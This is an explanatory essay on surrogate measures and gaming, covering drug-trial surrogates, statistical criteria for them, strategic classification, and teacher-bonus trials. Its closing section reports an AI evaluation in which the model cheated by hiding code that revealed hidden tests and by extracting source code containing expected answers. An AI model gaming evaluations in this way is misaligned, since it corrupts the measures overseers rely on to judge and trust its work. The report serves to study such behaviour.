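| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

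That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. NEJM Clinician's *Final Report CAST Study* gives a similar final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

If the extra beats were only a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have left the death rate unchanged. It more than doubled, so either the drugs did harm in some other way or suppressing the beats was harmful, and the trial doesn't show which. Deaths from heart attacks with shock and from heart failure also rose, which suggests that the drugs did more than alter the heart's rhythm. The result also doesn't rule out a benefit from suppressing the beats by other means.

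### Cholesterol

HDL is often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it tend to have less heart disease, so torcetrapib, a drug that raises HDL, seemed promising. The ILLUMINATE trial randomly assigned 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease to take a statin with or without torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72 per cent in patients on torcetrapib, and LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25 per cent. But these patients died at 1.58 times the rate of the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19) and had major cardiovascular events at 1.25 times the rate. NEJM Clinician reports that the organisers had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years but stopped the trial after a median of 550 days.

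Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 points and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Either effect might explain the harm. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients whose blood pressure rose more had lower mortality than those whose pressure rose less. Aldosterone also lowers potassium, and patients whose potassium fell by more than the median had a higher risk of death. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because people who respond differently to a drug may differ in other ways. Barter, Rye and colleagues (2012), in *Relationship between atorvastatin dose and the harm caused by torcetrapib*, found harm only in patients on the lowest dose of the statin, whose death rate was 2.68 times as high with torcetrapib as without it. They made this comparison after seeing the trial's main results,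 and it doesn't identify a mechanism either.

An earlier trial had found that torcetrapib did not slow the build-up of plaque in the arteries, even though it changed cholesterol as expected. The large rise in HDL therefore probably did little good. Something else about the drug probably did the harm, though this is less certain than the lack of benefit.

A more recent trial, of the drug pelacarsen, found neither benefit nor harm. Pelacarsen lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol in the blood. HealthDay's *AHA* (2026) reports that researchers followed 8,322 patients with cardiovascular disease for a median of 4.7 years. Lipoprotein(a) was 72 per cent lower on the drug than on placebo at 12 months, but 12.3 per cent of patients on the drug had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 12.1 per cent on placebo. This could mean either that lipoprotein(a) and heart disease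 merely share a cause, or that the particle does its damage over decades and treatment came too late. BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026) adds that 35.1 per cent of patients on pelacarsen stopped taking it early, compared with 18.3 per cent on placebo. That would have diluted any benefit, but patients who took the drug without interruption did no better than those on placebo.

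### Surrogates that held up

HIV destroys immune cells, and HIV drugs stop the virus from multiplying. The drugs therefore prolong survival by lowering the amount of virus in the blood, the *viral load*, and the combinations that suppress it have greatly reduced deaths from AIDS. *Surrogate outcomes*, a study of submissions to Canada's Common Drug Review, found that the reviewers had accepted viral load as an endpoint in every HIV submission.

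The same reviewers never questioned HbA1c, a long-term measure of blood sugar, for insulin in type 1 diabetes, but they did not accept it for two of three oral drugs for type 2. Acceptance by a review body doesn't validate a surrogate, but judging each kind of treatment separately makes sense, because a new pill may lower blood sugar as insulin does and still have effects on the heart that insulin lacks.

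Even viral load is not a safe target for every conceivable drug. A drug that suppressed the virus perfectly but destroyed the liver would improve the measure and harm the patient. Evidence about the drugs in use and a good understanding of how they work protect patients from this.

### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for when a surrogate can replace the real outcome. Write T for the treatment, M for the surrogate and G for the outcome. In the usual summary, the treatment must affect both M and G, M must predict G, and

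P(G | M, T) = P(G | M).

This last criterion means that, for patients with the same value of the surrogate, knowing whether they had the treatment doesn't help predict the outcome. It is very demanding because any side effect that shortens or lengthens life violates it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) splits it into two requirements. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate, and no unobserved factor may affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

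The need to exclude unobserved factors is easy to overlook. Suppose half of the patients are robust and half are frail. A patient's chance of survival is 40 per cent, plus 20 percentage points if a marker is on and 30 points if the patient is robust. Without treatment, the marker is on only in robust patients. The treatment switches it on in everyone and has no other effect.

| Survival | Marker on | Marker off | All patients |
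|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 75% | no such patients | 75% |
| Untreated | 90% | 40% | 65% |

The treatment raises survival by 10 points. But among patients whose marker is on, the treated survive less often than the untreated, because half of the treated are frail and none of the untreated are. Prentice's criterion therefore fails, even though the treatment affects survival only through the marker. Randomising the treatment doesn't prevent this, because nobody randomised the marker.

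*Validation of a Longitudinal Marker as a Surrogate Using Mediation Analysis* describes a less strict alternative that Freedman and colleagues proposed, the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains. One estimates the effect with and without adjusting for the surrogate and computes

1 − (adjusted effect / total effect).

In the example, the adjusted effect is −15 points and the total effect is +10, so the proportion of the effect explained by the marker works out to 250 per cent. A proportion above 100 per cent makes no sense, and the cause is again the hidden difference between robust and frail patients.

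The criterion is hard to test even when there is no hidden factor. Suppose a trial has 1,000 patients in each group and about 10 per cent die. The margin of error on the difference in deaths is about 2.6 percentage points. If the drug's whole benefit is 2 points, the trial can't rule out that the drug does just as much harm or good by another path. A trial large enough to settle the matter would have measured the benefit directly, so nobody would need the surrogate for that drug. The result might not apply to the next drug, which might have a different side effect.

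### Comparing effects across trials

A more practical approach is to collect many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and compare each treatment's effects on the two. If treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome, a new treatment's effect on the surrogate can be used to roughly predict its effect on the outcome. The measured effects on the outcome already include the influence of any side effect common to these treatments.

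*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* ranks the evidence for a surrogate at three levels. The weakest is biological plausibility, followed by an association between the surrogate and the outcome in individual patients. The strongest is an association between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, known as *trial-level surrogacy*.

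A measure can be strongly associated with the goal across individuals even if raising the measure does little to raise the goal. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment*, a review of cancer drug appraisals by NICE, which advises the English health service, describes one appraisal that relied partly on complete response, meaning that doctors could find no remaining cancer after treatment. Patients with a complete response died at about half the rate of the others (a hazard ratio of 0.49). This may be partly because fitter patients with milder cancers both respond better and live longer, so the hazard ratio doesn't show how much longer people will live if a new drug increases the number of complete responses. Targeted Oncology's *Rethinking Rectal Cancer End Points* reports that complete response has not held up as a surrogate for survival in rectal cancer.

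Researchers usually summarise trial-level surrogacy by R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate account for. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* reviews 39 evaluations of 12 surrogates for survival in colorectal cancer. Only disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, consistently had high-quality evidence. The table gives the median R² for three surrogates, and what each would mean for a hypothetical drug whose surrogate result predicts 2 extra months of life. It assumes that the true effects of different drugs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 months:

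| Surrogate | Median R² | Likely range of the true effect (95%) | Chance that the drug shortens life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease-free survival | 0.92 | 0.9 to 3.1 months gained | 0.02% |
| Progression-free survival | 0.55 | 0.6 lost to 4.6 gained | 7% |
| Response rate | 0.33 | 1.2 lost to 5.2 gained | 11% |

*Progression-free survival* is the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, and the *response rate* is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. The figure for disease-free survival comes from colon cancer that has not spread to other organs, and the other two come from cancer that has, so the three measures are not alternatives for the same patients.

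Germany's institute for assessing treatments judges surrogates by cut-offs for the correlation R, according to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment*. A surrogate is highly reliable if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for R lies at or above 0.85, invalid if the whole interval lies at or below 0.70, and uncertain otherwise. This test is strict for surrogates that few trials have examined. In *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in randomized clinical trials testing antibody-drug conjugates*, Oriecuia and Specchia (2025) studied a class of cancer drugs and found an R² of 0.77 for response rate in breast cancer, with an interval from 0.51 to 0.90. The lower end corresponds to an R of 0.71, so response rate remains uncertain by the German standard despite the high estimate.

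A good record across trials still covers only treatments like those tested. *Uncertain magnitude of benefit* recommends validating a surrogate separately for each drug class and each stage of treatment. The torcetrapib case supports this advice, since evidence from statins could not have revealed torcetrapib's side effect, which statins lack.

### How many accepted surrogates pass

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts two kinds of surrogate. *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint* explains that a surrogate must be "known to predict" clinical benefit to support full approval, but only "reasonably likely" to do so to support accelerated approval. The FDA publishes a list of the surrogates it accepts.

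*Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) looked for published analyses across trials for 37 surrogates on that list, used in 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. The researchers found none for 22 of the surrogates. For the other 15, they found 54 analyses covering 109 surrogate-outcome pairs. Of the 59 pairs with a reported correlation, only 10 had at least one correlation of 0.85 or higher.

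A surrogate that nobody has analysed may still be valid, and the FDA can use trial data that outsiders can't see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that FDA officials used to describe an analysis across trials as the usual minimum for full approval, but now say they weigh many sources, including laboratory evidence and the agency's own analyses. That defence is weaker in cancer, where only 1 of the 15 analyses the FDA has conducted found a strong correlation between the surrogate and survival. The published list also omits the strength of the evidence for each surrogate. Joshua Wallach, who led the 2024 review, wants the FDA to add a summary of it (Jordan 2024, *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers Used as Endpoints*).

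The NICE review found a similar gap in England. The cancer appraisals it examined contained 37 proposed surrogates but explicitly reported a measure of association with the final outcome for only 6 of them.

As a safeguard, accelerated approval requires the manufacturer to run a confirmatory trial later. According to FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval*, the agency stops accepting a surrogate for accelerated approval if confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit. But a confirmatory trial can expose a bad surrogate only if it measures something other than that surrogate. AJMC's *Concerns Persist Over Reliance on Surrogate End Points in FDA Accelerated Approvals* describes a 2025 study of 50 accelerated approvals outside cancer. The FDA had converted 19 of them to regular approval, 10 on the basis of surrogates, and 7 products had used the same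 endpoint again.

For cancer drugs, the endpoints behind approvals have become weaker. A 2026 study of 385 approvals, which Al-Faruque (2026), in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, summarises, found these shares:

| Main endpoint of the trial | 2006–2010 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall survival | 40% | 18.7% |
| Progression-free survival | 36.7% | 32.9% |
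| Response rate | 10% | 42.6% |

The share of approvals based on studies with no comparison group also rose, from 12.9 to 37.2 per cent. Without a comparison group, researchers can't reliably tell whether a drug extends life, even after a long follow-up. Regulators can have reasons to accept weak evidence for a while, such as when patients have no other treatment, but most recent approvals based on surrogates were regular ones, which don't carry the same duty to run a confirmatory trial.

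### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can reduce survival even if it raises a marker on average and raising the marker improves survival on average. Chen, Geng and Jia called this the *surrogate paradox*. It can occur even when the treatment has no side effects.

Suppose a treatment switches a marker on in 60 per cent of patients, but the marker does not affect their survival, and half of them survive. In the other 40 per cent, the treatment switches the marker off, and these patients survive only when it is on.

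| Patients | Marker without treatment | Marker with treatment | Survival without treatment | Survival with treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | off | on | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | on | off | 100% | 0% |
| All | 0.4 on average | 0.6 on average | 70% | 30% |

With treatment, the marker's average rises from 0.4 to 0.6 while survival falls by 40 percentage points. The usual checks would not reveal this harm. Switching the marker on in everyone would save more patients than switching it off in everyone, so its average effect is positive. The marker also predicts survival both with and without treatment. Without treatment, 100 per cent of patients with the marker on survive, compared with 50 per cent of those with it off. With treatment, the figures are 50 and 0 per cent.

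The treatment raises the marker in the wrong people. When the treatment works only through the marker,

average change in G = (average change in M) × (average effect of M on G) + covariance,

where the covariance is positive if the treatment raises the marker most in the people whom the marker helps most. Here the average change is 0.2, the average effect is 0.4 and their product is 0.08. The covariance is −0.48, which gives −0.40. If the marker did the same for everyone, the covariance would be zero and the paradox could not occur without another path.

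Chen, Geng and Jia derived criteria for when the paradox can occur. VanderWeele later showed that a positive association between surrogate and outcome doesn't generally guarantee that a treatment affects both in the same direction, as *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) recounts. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out three conditions from this line of work that together exclude the paradox:

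1. Among treated patients, and also among untreated patients, those with a higher marker tend to have better outcomes.
2. For any level of the marker, at least as many patients exceed it with treatment as without.
3. At the same level of the marker, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones.

These conditions are enough because the change in survival can be split into two steps, and the conditions prevent a fall in either. Among untreated patients, 70 per cent survive. The first step raises the share of patients with the marker on from 40 to 60 per cent but keeps the untreated survival rate at each marker level, so survival rises to 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80 per cent. Conditions 1 and 2 ensure that this step can't lower survival. The second step replaces the untreated survival rates with the treated ones, so survival falls to 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30 per cent. Condition 3, the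 only one this example violates, would rule out such a fall.

Prentice's criterion is the special case of condition 3 in which treated and untreated patients at the same marker level do equally well. Condition 3 itself also allows the treatment to help in ways that bypass the marker. Testing it still requires data on the outcome, so a trial that records only the marker isn't enough. A treatment can help without meeting all the conditions. The treatment for robust and frail patients saves lives even though it also violates condition 3, since treated patients with the marker on survive less often than untreated patients with the marker on.

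Causal assumptions can also rule out the paradox. If the treatment works only through the marker, never lowers it in anyone, and a higher marker never harms anyone, then the treatment harms nobody. All three conditions matter. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) considers cases where the last two hold but the treatment still harms some people. For example, a drug may save 10 per cent of patients through the marker and kill 3 per cent by another path. On average it raises survival by 7 percentage points, so the paradox doesn't arise for the average, but measuring the marker would not reveal these deaths.

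### The surrogate index

Economists face the same difficulty when the outcome takes years to appear. Susan Athey and her co-authors proposed combining several short-term outcomes into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-term outcome. The analyst uses past records to fit a formula that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term ones, applies it to everyone in a new experiment, and compares the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

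Suppose that in past records, 80 per cent of people who had a job after one year also had one after nine years, compared with 40 per cent of those who had no job after one year. In an experiment, a training course raises employment after one year from 50 to 60 per cent. The predicted employment rate after nine years is then 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 per cent with the course and 60 per cent without it, so the estimated long-term effect is 4 points.

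*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this estimate:

- *No confounding in the experiment.* Among people with the same background, who gets the treatment has nothing to do with how they would have done anyway. Random assignment ensures this.
- *Surrogacy.* Once one knows a person's short-term outcomes and background, the treatment provides no further information about the long-term outcome. This is Prentice's criterion for several measures at once.
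- *Comparability.* The short-term outcomes predict the long-term one in the same way in the past records and in the experiment, which may fail if the people or the job market differ.

Using several short-term outcomes makes surrogacy more plausible. Employment alone would miss the benefit of a course that leads to better jobs rather than more jobs, but employment and wages together would capture some of it.

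Athey and her co-authors tested the index on a job-training experiment in California with nine years of results. They found that employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over all nine years, with a standard error 35 per cent smaller than that of an estimate from the full results. A prediction can be more precise than the real outcome because it leaves out later events unrelated to the training, such as illness or a factory closure. But if surrogacy fails, the index gives a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The test is encouraging for employment programmes whose benefits appear early, but much less informative about a degree that keeps people out of work for the first three years.

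*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested the method in a business, comparing an index based on early data with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the effects estimated with the index were statistically indistinguishable from those based on the revenue itself. The researchers also used each measure to decide which customers to treat. Raw early revenue was a poor target, because choosing customers to maximise it over the first one to six months was not detectably better than the company's existing practice.

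*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes a simpler method in which a company multiplies the short-run effect on a measure by a fixed conversion factor. If half of a typical gain fades, the company predicts that a 2 per cent rise in first-week viewing will shrink to 1 per cent in the long run. This works only for changes that fade at about the usual rate. Misleading headlines might raise viewing in the first week but drive people away later, and any positive conversion factor would still predict a long-run gain.

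*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) used 200 experiments at Netflix to test whether the index leads to good decisions, a less demanding standard than whether every estimate is right. It concluded that the index finds enough of the changes with real long-term benefits that the gain from faster testing outweighs the loss of reliability. For example, if an eight-week test finds every good change and a two-week test with an index finds 70 per cent of them, a team that runs one test at a time can fit four short tests into the time of one long test. It will then find 2.8 times as many good changes, provided that it has enough ideas to try. This reasoning suits a company that can reverse a mistake, but hardly a regulator who approves a drug once.

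A hidden cause can still make the index badly wrong. For the robust and frail patients, survival in past records of untreated people would be 90 per cent with the marker on and 40 per cent with it off. The index would therefore predict that the treatment raises survival from 65 to 90 per cent, a gain of 25 points, when the true gain is 10. Adding more short-term outcomes helps only if they reveal who is frail.

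Past experiments can be used to get round this problem, because they change the marker independently of how robust patients are. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) develops methods of this kind. If an earlier randomised treatment raised the share of patients with the marker on by 50 percentage points and survival by 10, then the marker raises survival by 10/50, or 20 points, among the patients it is switched on for. That is the correct figure in this example, whereas the untreated patients' records had suggested 50. The calculation fails if the earlier treatments also affected survival by other paths. With many experiments, an analyst can at least check whether the estimates of the marker's effect are consistent. If they are not, the treatments may have affected survival by other paths, or the marker may help some patients more than others.

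## When the people or systems measured can respond

Teachers, job applicants and trained AI systems can change their behaviour in response to how they are scored, whereas a tumour does not grow differently because a regulator has chosen its size as an endpoint. These changes may do nothing for the goal. The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the danger in 1976. According to Campbell's law, the more decision-makers rely on a social indicator, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it should monitor. Campbell therefore expected damage to teaching as well as to test scores. He thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but not when the scores had become the aim.

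### The cheapest way to a point

A reward gives people a reason to look for the easiest way to raise the score, whether or not it serves the goal. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) quotes the education researcher Daniel Koretz's list of seven kinds of test preparation: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests want the first three. Reallocation shifts effort to whatever the test measures, which does harm when the test omits something important. Coaching in test-taking tricks and cheating are gaming, because they raise the score without adding to what pupils know.

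People find ways to raise test scores that a test's designers would hardly think of. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) cites a study that found that school districts in Virginia served lunches with more calories on important test days. Another study estimated that 4 to 5 per cent of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped their pupils cheat.

A measure is safe against gaming if improving takes less effort per point than gaming does, once expected penalties are counted. Suppose a student needs 2 units of effort to gain a point by studying and 0.5 to gain one by cheating, and the examiners impose a penalty equivalent to 10 units for each dishonest point they catch. If they catch a share d of such points, the effort and expected penalty for a dishonest point add up to 0.5 + 10d. This total exceeds 2, which makes studying the better option, when the examiners catch more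 than 15 per cent of dishonest points.

The penalty has to grow with the number of points. If it is a single 10 for the whole exam, a student who wants 20 points needs 40 units of effort to earn them by studying. Cheating takes 10 units of effort plus an expected penalty of 10d, where d is the chance of detection, so the total is at most 20. Cancelling the points as well doesn't help much when detection is rare. If d is 15 per cent, the cheat keeps 17 points on average for a total of 11.5 in effort and expected penalty, or about 0.68 a point.

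The size of the reward matters too, because each extra point usually takes more studying than the last. Suppose the first point takes 0.1 units of effort by studying, the second 0.2 and so on, while a dishonest point always takes 2, counting the expected penalty as effort. If a point is worth 1.5 units to the student, she studies until she has 15 points and never cheats. If it is worth 3, she studies until she has 20 and then cheats for as many more as she can get. Raising the reward further adds only cheating. A trial with a small reward could therefore show no gaming even if the same measure would fail at higher stakes.

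### When a scoring rule can bring about the desired effort

An evaluator who can't make gaming harder may still be able to change how the scores count. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the evaluator sees only a few scores, and the person measured divides a fixed amount of effort among activities that raise them. Their main example is a teacher who sees a test score and a homework score. A student can raise both scores by studying, raise the test score by cheating, or raise the homework score by copying.

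Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both a student's test score and homework score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score alone. Studying is then the slower way to raise either score. But if the grade is the average of the two, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, while an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. If the test counts for 80 per cent of the grade, cheating adds 2.4 and the student will cheat. Studying is best for the student as long as the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of the grade.

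If cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour, no weighting works. The student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same two scores and have 12 minutes left to raise them further. In general, the teacher can get the student to spend all her effort on studying only if

(test points from studying / test points from cheating) + (homework points from studying / homework points from copying) ≥ 1,

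with all points counted per hour of effort. The sum is 1.33 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards higher scores can produce a given division of effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too. So if no set of weights works, no other rule that rewards higher scores will either, and the teacher has to observe other scores or make gaming slower. Whether suitable weights exist does not depend on the student's total effort or how quickly returns diminish, although the weights themselves do.

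Grading more pieces of work discourages cheating if studying raises every score but a student has to cheat on each piece separately. If cheating on one piece is five times as fast as studying, five pieces are just enough to cancel the time saved. Adding pieces makes no difference if one trick raises every score at once, as it might if the student pays somebody to do all the work. Similarly, a review site may do well to rank restaurants by both ratings and visits, because better food raises both, while an owner who cheats has to buy fake reviews and fake visits separately.

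Keeping the rule secret is less promising. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that people can infer a lot about it from the decisions, and that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result assumes that the evaluator knows how each activity affects each score and that the person measured responds in the way that is best for them. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who may not fully understand the rule and to more general assumptions about how burdensome effort is. A teacher may also find several mixtures of effort acceptable and want the best of them. Finding it is easy when there are few activities, but Kleinberg and Raghavan show that it can be computationally intractable when there are many.

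### Telling gaming from improvement

The teacher in this example already knows that studying produces learning and copying doesn't. Much of the research on automated decisions ignores this distinction and treats every response as gaming. *Strategic Classification* (2015) presents an early formal model for keeping a decision rule accurate when people know the rule and alter their data. In experiments on real data, its rules were more accurate than standard ones even when there was only a little gaming.

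This kind of defence can burden honest people. Suppose a lender wants borrowers with a credit score of at least 600, and anyone can easily fake up to 50 points. The lender can restore the intended standard by requiring 650, but then an honest applicant with a score of 620 has to fake 30 points or go without the loan.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) define the improvement from a rule as the average value of the goal after people respond to the rule, minus the average before. They say a rule encourages improvement if this difference is positive and encourages gaming otherwise. These labels are coarse, because a test that leads one student in ten to study and the other nine to cheat still raises average learning, and so counts as encouraging improvement.

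The paper's running example is a company that selects software engineers partly by how much they have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing more makes applicants better engineers only if it builds skill. The company's records could show the same correlation between contributions and skill if skilled people simply contribute more.

A measure that has no effect on the goal can still encourage improvement if the easiest way to raise it includes doing something that does affect the goal. Suppose practice improves skill, and contributions only reflect it. Raising contributions by one unit takes 0.625 units of effort without extra practice, but 0.5 with half a unit of extra practice, because a practised programmer contributes more easily. An applicant who wants only a higher score will therefore practise, and her skill will rise by half a unit. So the company needs to know what causes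 skill and how much effort each activity takes applicants.

Miller and colleagues prove that any general method needs this causal knowledge. If a procedure could take any set of data, along with how hard each trait is to change, and either find a rule that encourages improvement or report that none exists, it could also reveal the direction of every causal link. To test a link between practice and skill, one would call skill the goal and let people change only practice. The procedure would find a rule if practice affects skill, and report that none exists if skill affects practice, because changing practice would then do nothing for skill. Records alone generally can't settle which way such links run, so a procedure that works only from records can't exist.

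The proof assumes that some change to a cause can always improve its effect on average. It also covers only methods that must work in every case, so a teacher can still rely on what she already knows about studying. Miller and colleagues conclude only that attempts to encourage improvement without causal analysis are unlikely to succeed, and they say their results are not barriers to such analysis. One way to get causal knowledge is to introduce a reward in some places at random and measure the effect on the goal.

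### Two trials of pay for test scores

Two randomised trials did this with rewards for teachers and reached quite different results. In Kenya, the Dutch charity International Child Support chose 50 primary schools at random from 100 low-scoring ones and offered their teachers prizes in 1998 and 1999. Glewwe and colleagues compared these schools with the other 50. The prizes were goods such as suits and tea sets, worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary, and 24 schools won them for high or improved average scores on district exams.

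To discourage teachers from pushing weak pupils out, the charity gave every pupil who missed an exam a low score. On the multiple-choice papers this score was 15, but a pupil who guessed every answer would get about 25, so schools could easily gain points by getting more pupils to sit the exams. By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula that decided the prizes. About two-thirds of this lead came from getting more enrolled pupils to sit the exams, and the dropout rate did not change.

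Among pupils who sat the district exams, those in the prize schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher. The charity also set its own exams, with no prizes attached, and the difference on those was about zero. Teachers were absent as often as before and set no more homework, but headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions. Pupils also gained more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests they had learned not to leave a question unanswered.

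In *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, India, from 2005 to 2007. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus based on their own pupils' average gain in maths and language. In another 100, all teachers could earn a bonus based on the school's average gain, and the remaining 100 had no bonuses. The bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of gain, above a threshold of 5 points in the first year. The average bonus was designed to be about 3 per cent of annual salary.

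| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with rewards | 50 | 200 |
| Schools without rewards | 50 | 100 |
| Gain on rewarded tests in year 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 in maths, 0.17 in language |
| Gain on unrewarded tests in year 2 | about 0 | 0.11 in science, 0.18 in social studies |
| Teacher attendance | no detectable change | not the main source of the gains |

The gains are in standard deviations. In India, they were about as large on new questions as on repeated ones, and on free-answer questions as on multiple-choice ones. Pupils in the bonus schools also did better on questions in unfamiliar formats, which were meant to check understanding. Teachers' attendance didn't explain the gains, but teachers taught more, and more effectively, when they were present.

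Muralidharan and Sundararaman made gaming difficult. Outside teams gave the tests, checked who was sitting them and had the answers marked centrally the same day. A pupil who missed the final test counted as having made no gain in the first year, and as having lost 5 points in the second. Because the bonus rose with every pupil's gain, teachers had no reason to concentrate on pupils near a pass mark. A bad year also did not lower the next year's target. The researchers still detected two cases of cheating in the second year, which they excluded.

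### Why the results differed

Muralidharan and Sundararaman give two reasons to expect teacher bonuses to work in India. A quarter of the teachers there were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching, so they had a lot of room to increase their effort in response to a bonus. Indian schools also centre on exams, so preparing for a test may not differ much from good teaching. The first reason doesn't distinguish the two trials, since about 20 per cent of the Kenyan teachers were also absent. The second could, but neither trial measured how close test preparation was to good teaching.

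The form of the reward may matter more. Kenyan teachers won or lost as a school, typically with a staff of 12, and extra effort earned a reward only if it moved the school into the winning group. In India, schools had about three teachers, and every further point of gain added to the bonus. After two years the gain was 0.28 in schools with individual bonuses and 0.15 in those with shared ones, close to Kenya's 0.14. This comparison suggests that the Kenyan scheme gave teachers too little reason to do more than what took the least effort, as Glewwe and colleagues also suspected. It doesn't explain why the Kenyan pupils gained nothing on the unrewarded exams.

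Part of that contrast could be due to chance or to differences in the tests. The 95 per cent intervals for the Kenyan gains overlap, running from about −0.14 to 0.11 on the unrewarded exams and from about 0 to 0.28 on the rewarded ones. The unrewarded exams in Kenya also tested similar subjects in a new format, while those in India tested different subjects. Glewwe and colleagues point out that general test-taking skills could have carried over between subjects in India. The similar gains on free answers make this less likely, but those answers came from the maths and language tests, which counted towards the bonus.

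Only the Kenyan results cover a year after the rewards ended. The lead on the prize formula fell to 0.03. The lead on the exams themselves was about 0.08, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish lasting learning from none. Muralidharan and Sundararaman caution that the effects of almost all education programmes seem to fade when the programmes stop, so fading alone is not evidence of gaming. Glewwe and colleagues, however, cite other programmes in the same part of Kenya whose gains lasted. The Indian results cover two years in which bonuses were still on offer. An outside review, Social Programs That Work's *Evidence Summary for Teacher Performance Pay in India*, reports gains in all four subjects over two to three years, but it doesn't show how much of those gains pupils would keep without the bonuses.

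### A second test without stakes

The unrewarded exams in Kenya worked as an *audit test*, a second test that nobody has a reason to game. A rise of 0.5 standard deviations on a rewarded test could be all learning (G), all discrepancy (ξ) or a mixture. On an audit test of the same material, ξ should stay about the same from year to year, so the change in the score is roughly the change in learning. If the audit score rises by only 0.1 standard deviations, about 0.4 of the 0.5 on the rewarded test is score inflation.

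Glewwe and colleagues describe Koretz's findings on a Kentucky programme that rewarded teachers for results. Scores on the test that determined the rewards rose by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations, but gains on another test with no rewards attached were much smaller. Some of the gap may reflect differences in what the two tests covered, but a rise of half a standard deviation in real knowledge should have shown up clearly on both.

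An audit test has to cover the same material with new questions, preferably in a different format. In the first year of the Kenyan trial, the charity's exams were multiple choice like the district ones, and the estimated gains on the two were nearly the same. The gap appeared in the second year, when teachers understood the scheme better and most of the charity's questions were fill-in-the-blank. If the charity had kept using multiple choice, it could have mistaken practice in that format for learning.

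Pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't count, which lowers their scores. If they try equally hard each year, this mostly cancels out when the years are compared. The audit doesn't have to test every pupil. With a separate random sample of 400 pupils each year, the margin of error on the change is about 0.14 standard deviations, small enough to detect inflation of 0.4 standard deviations. Testing whole classes would require more pupils, since classmates tend to have similar scores. The audit stays useful only as long as nobody attaches rewards to it.

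### Cheating in an AI evaluation

AI systems can also pass a test in ways its designers didn't intend. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, defined here as the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that the model completes half the time.

METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

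| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

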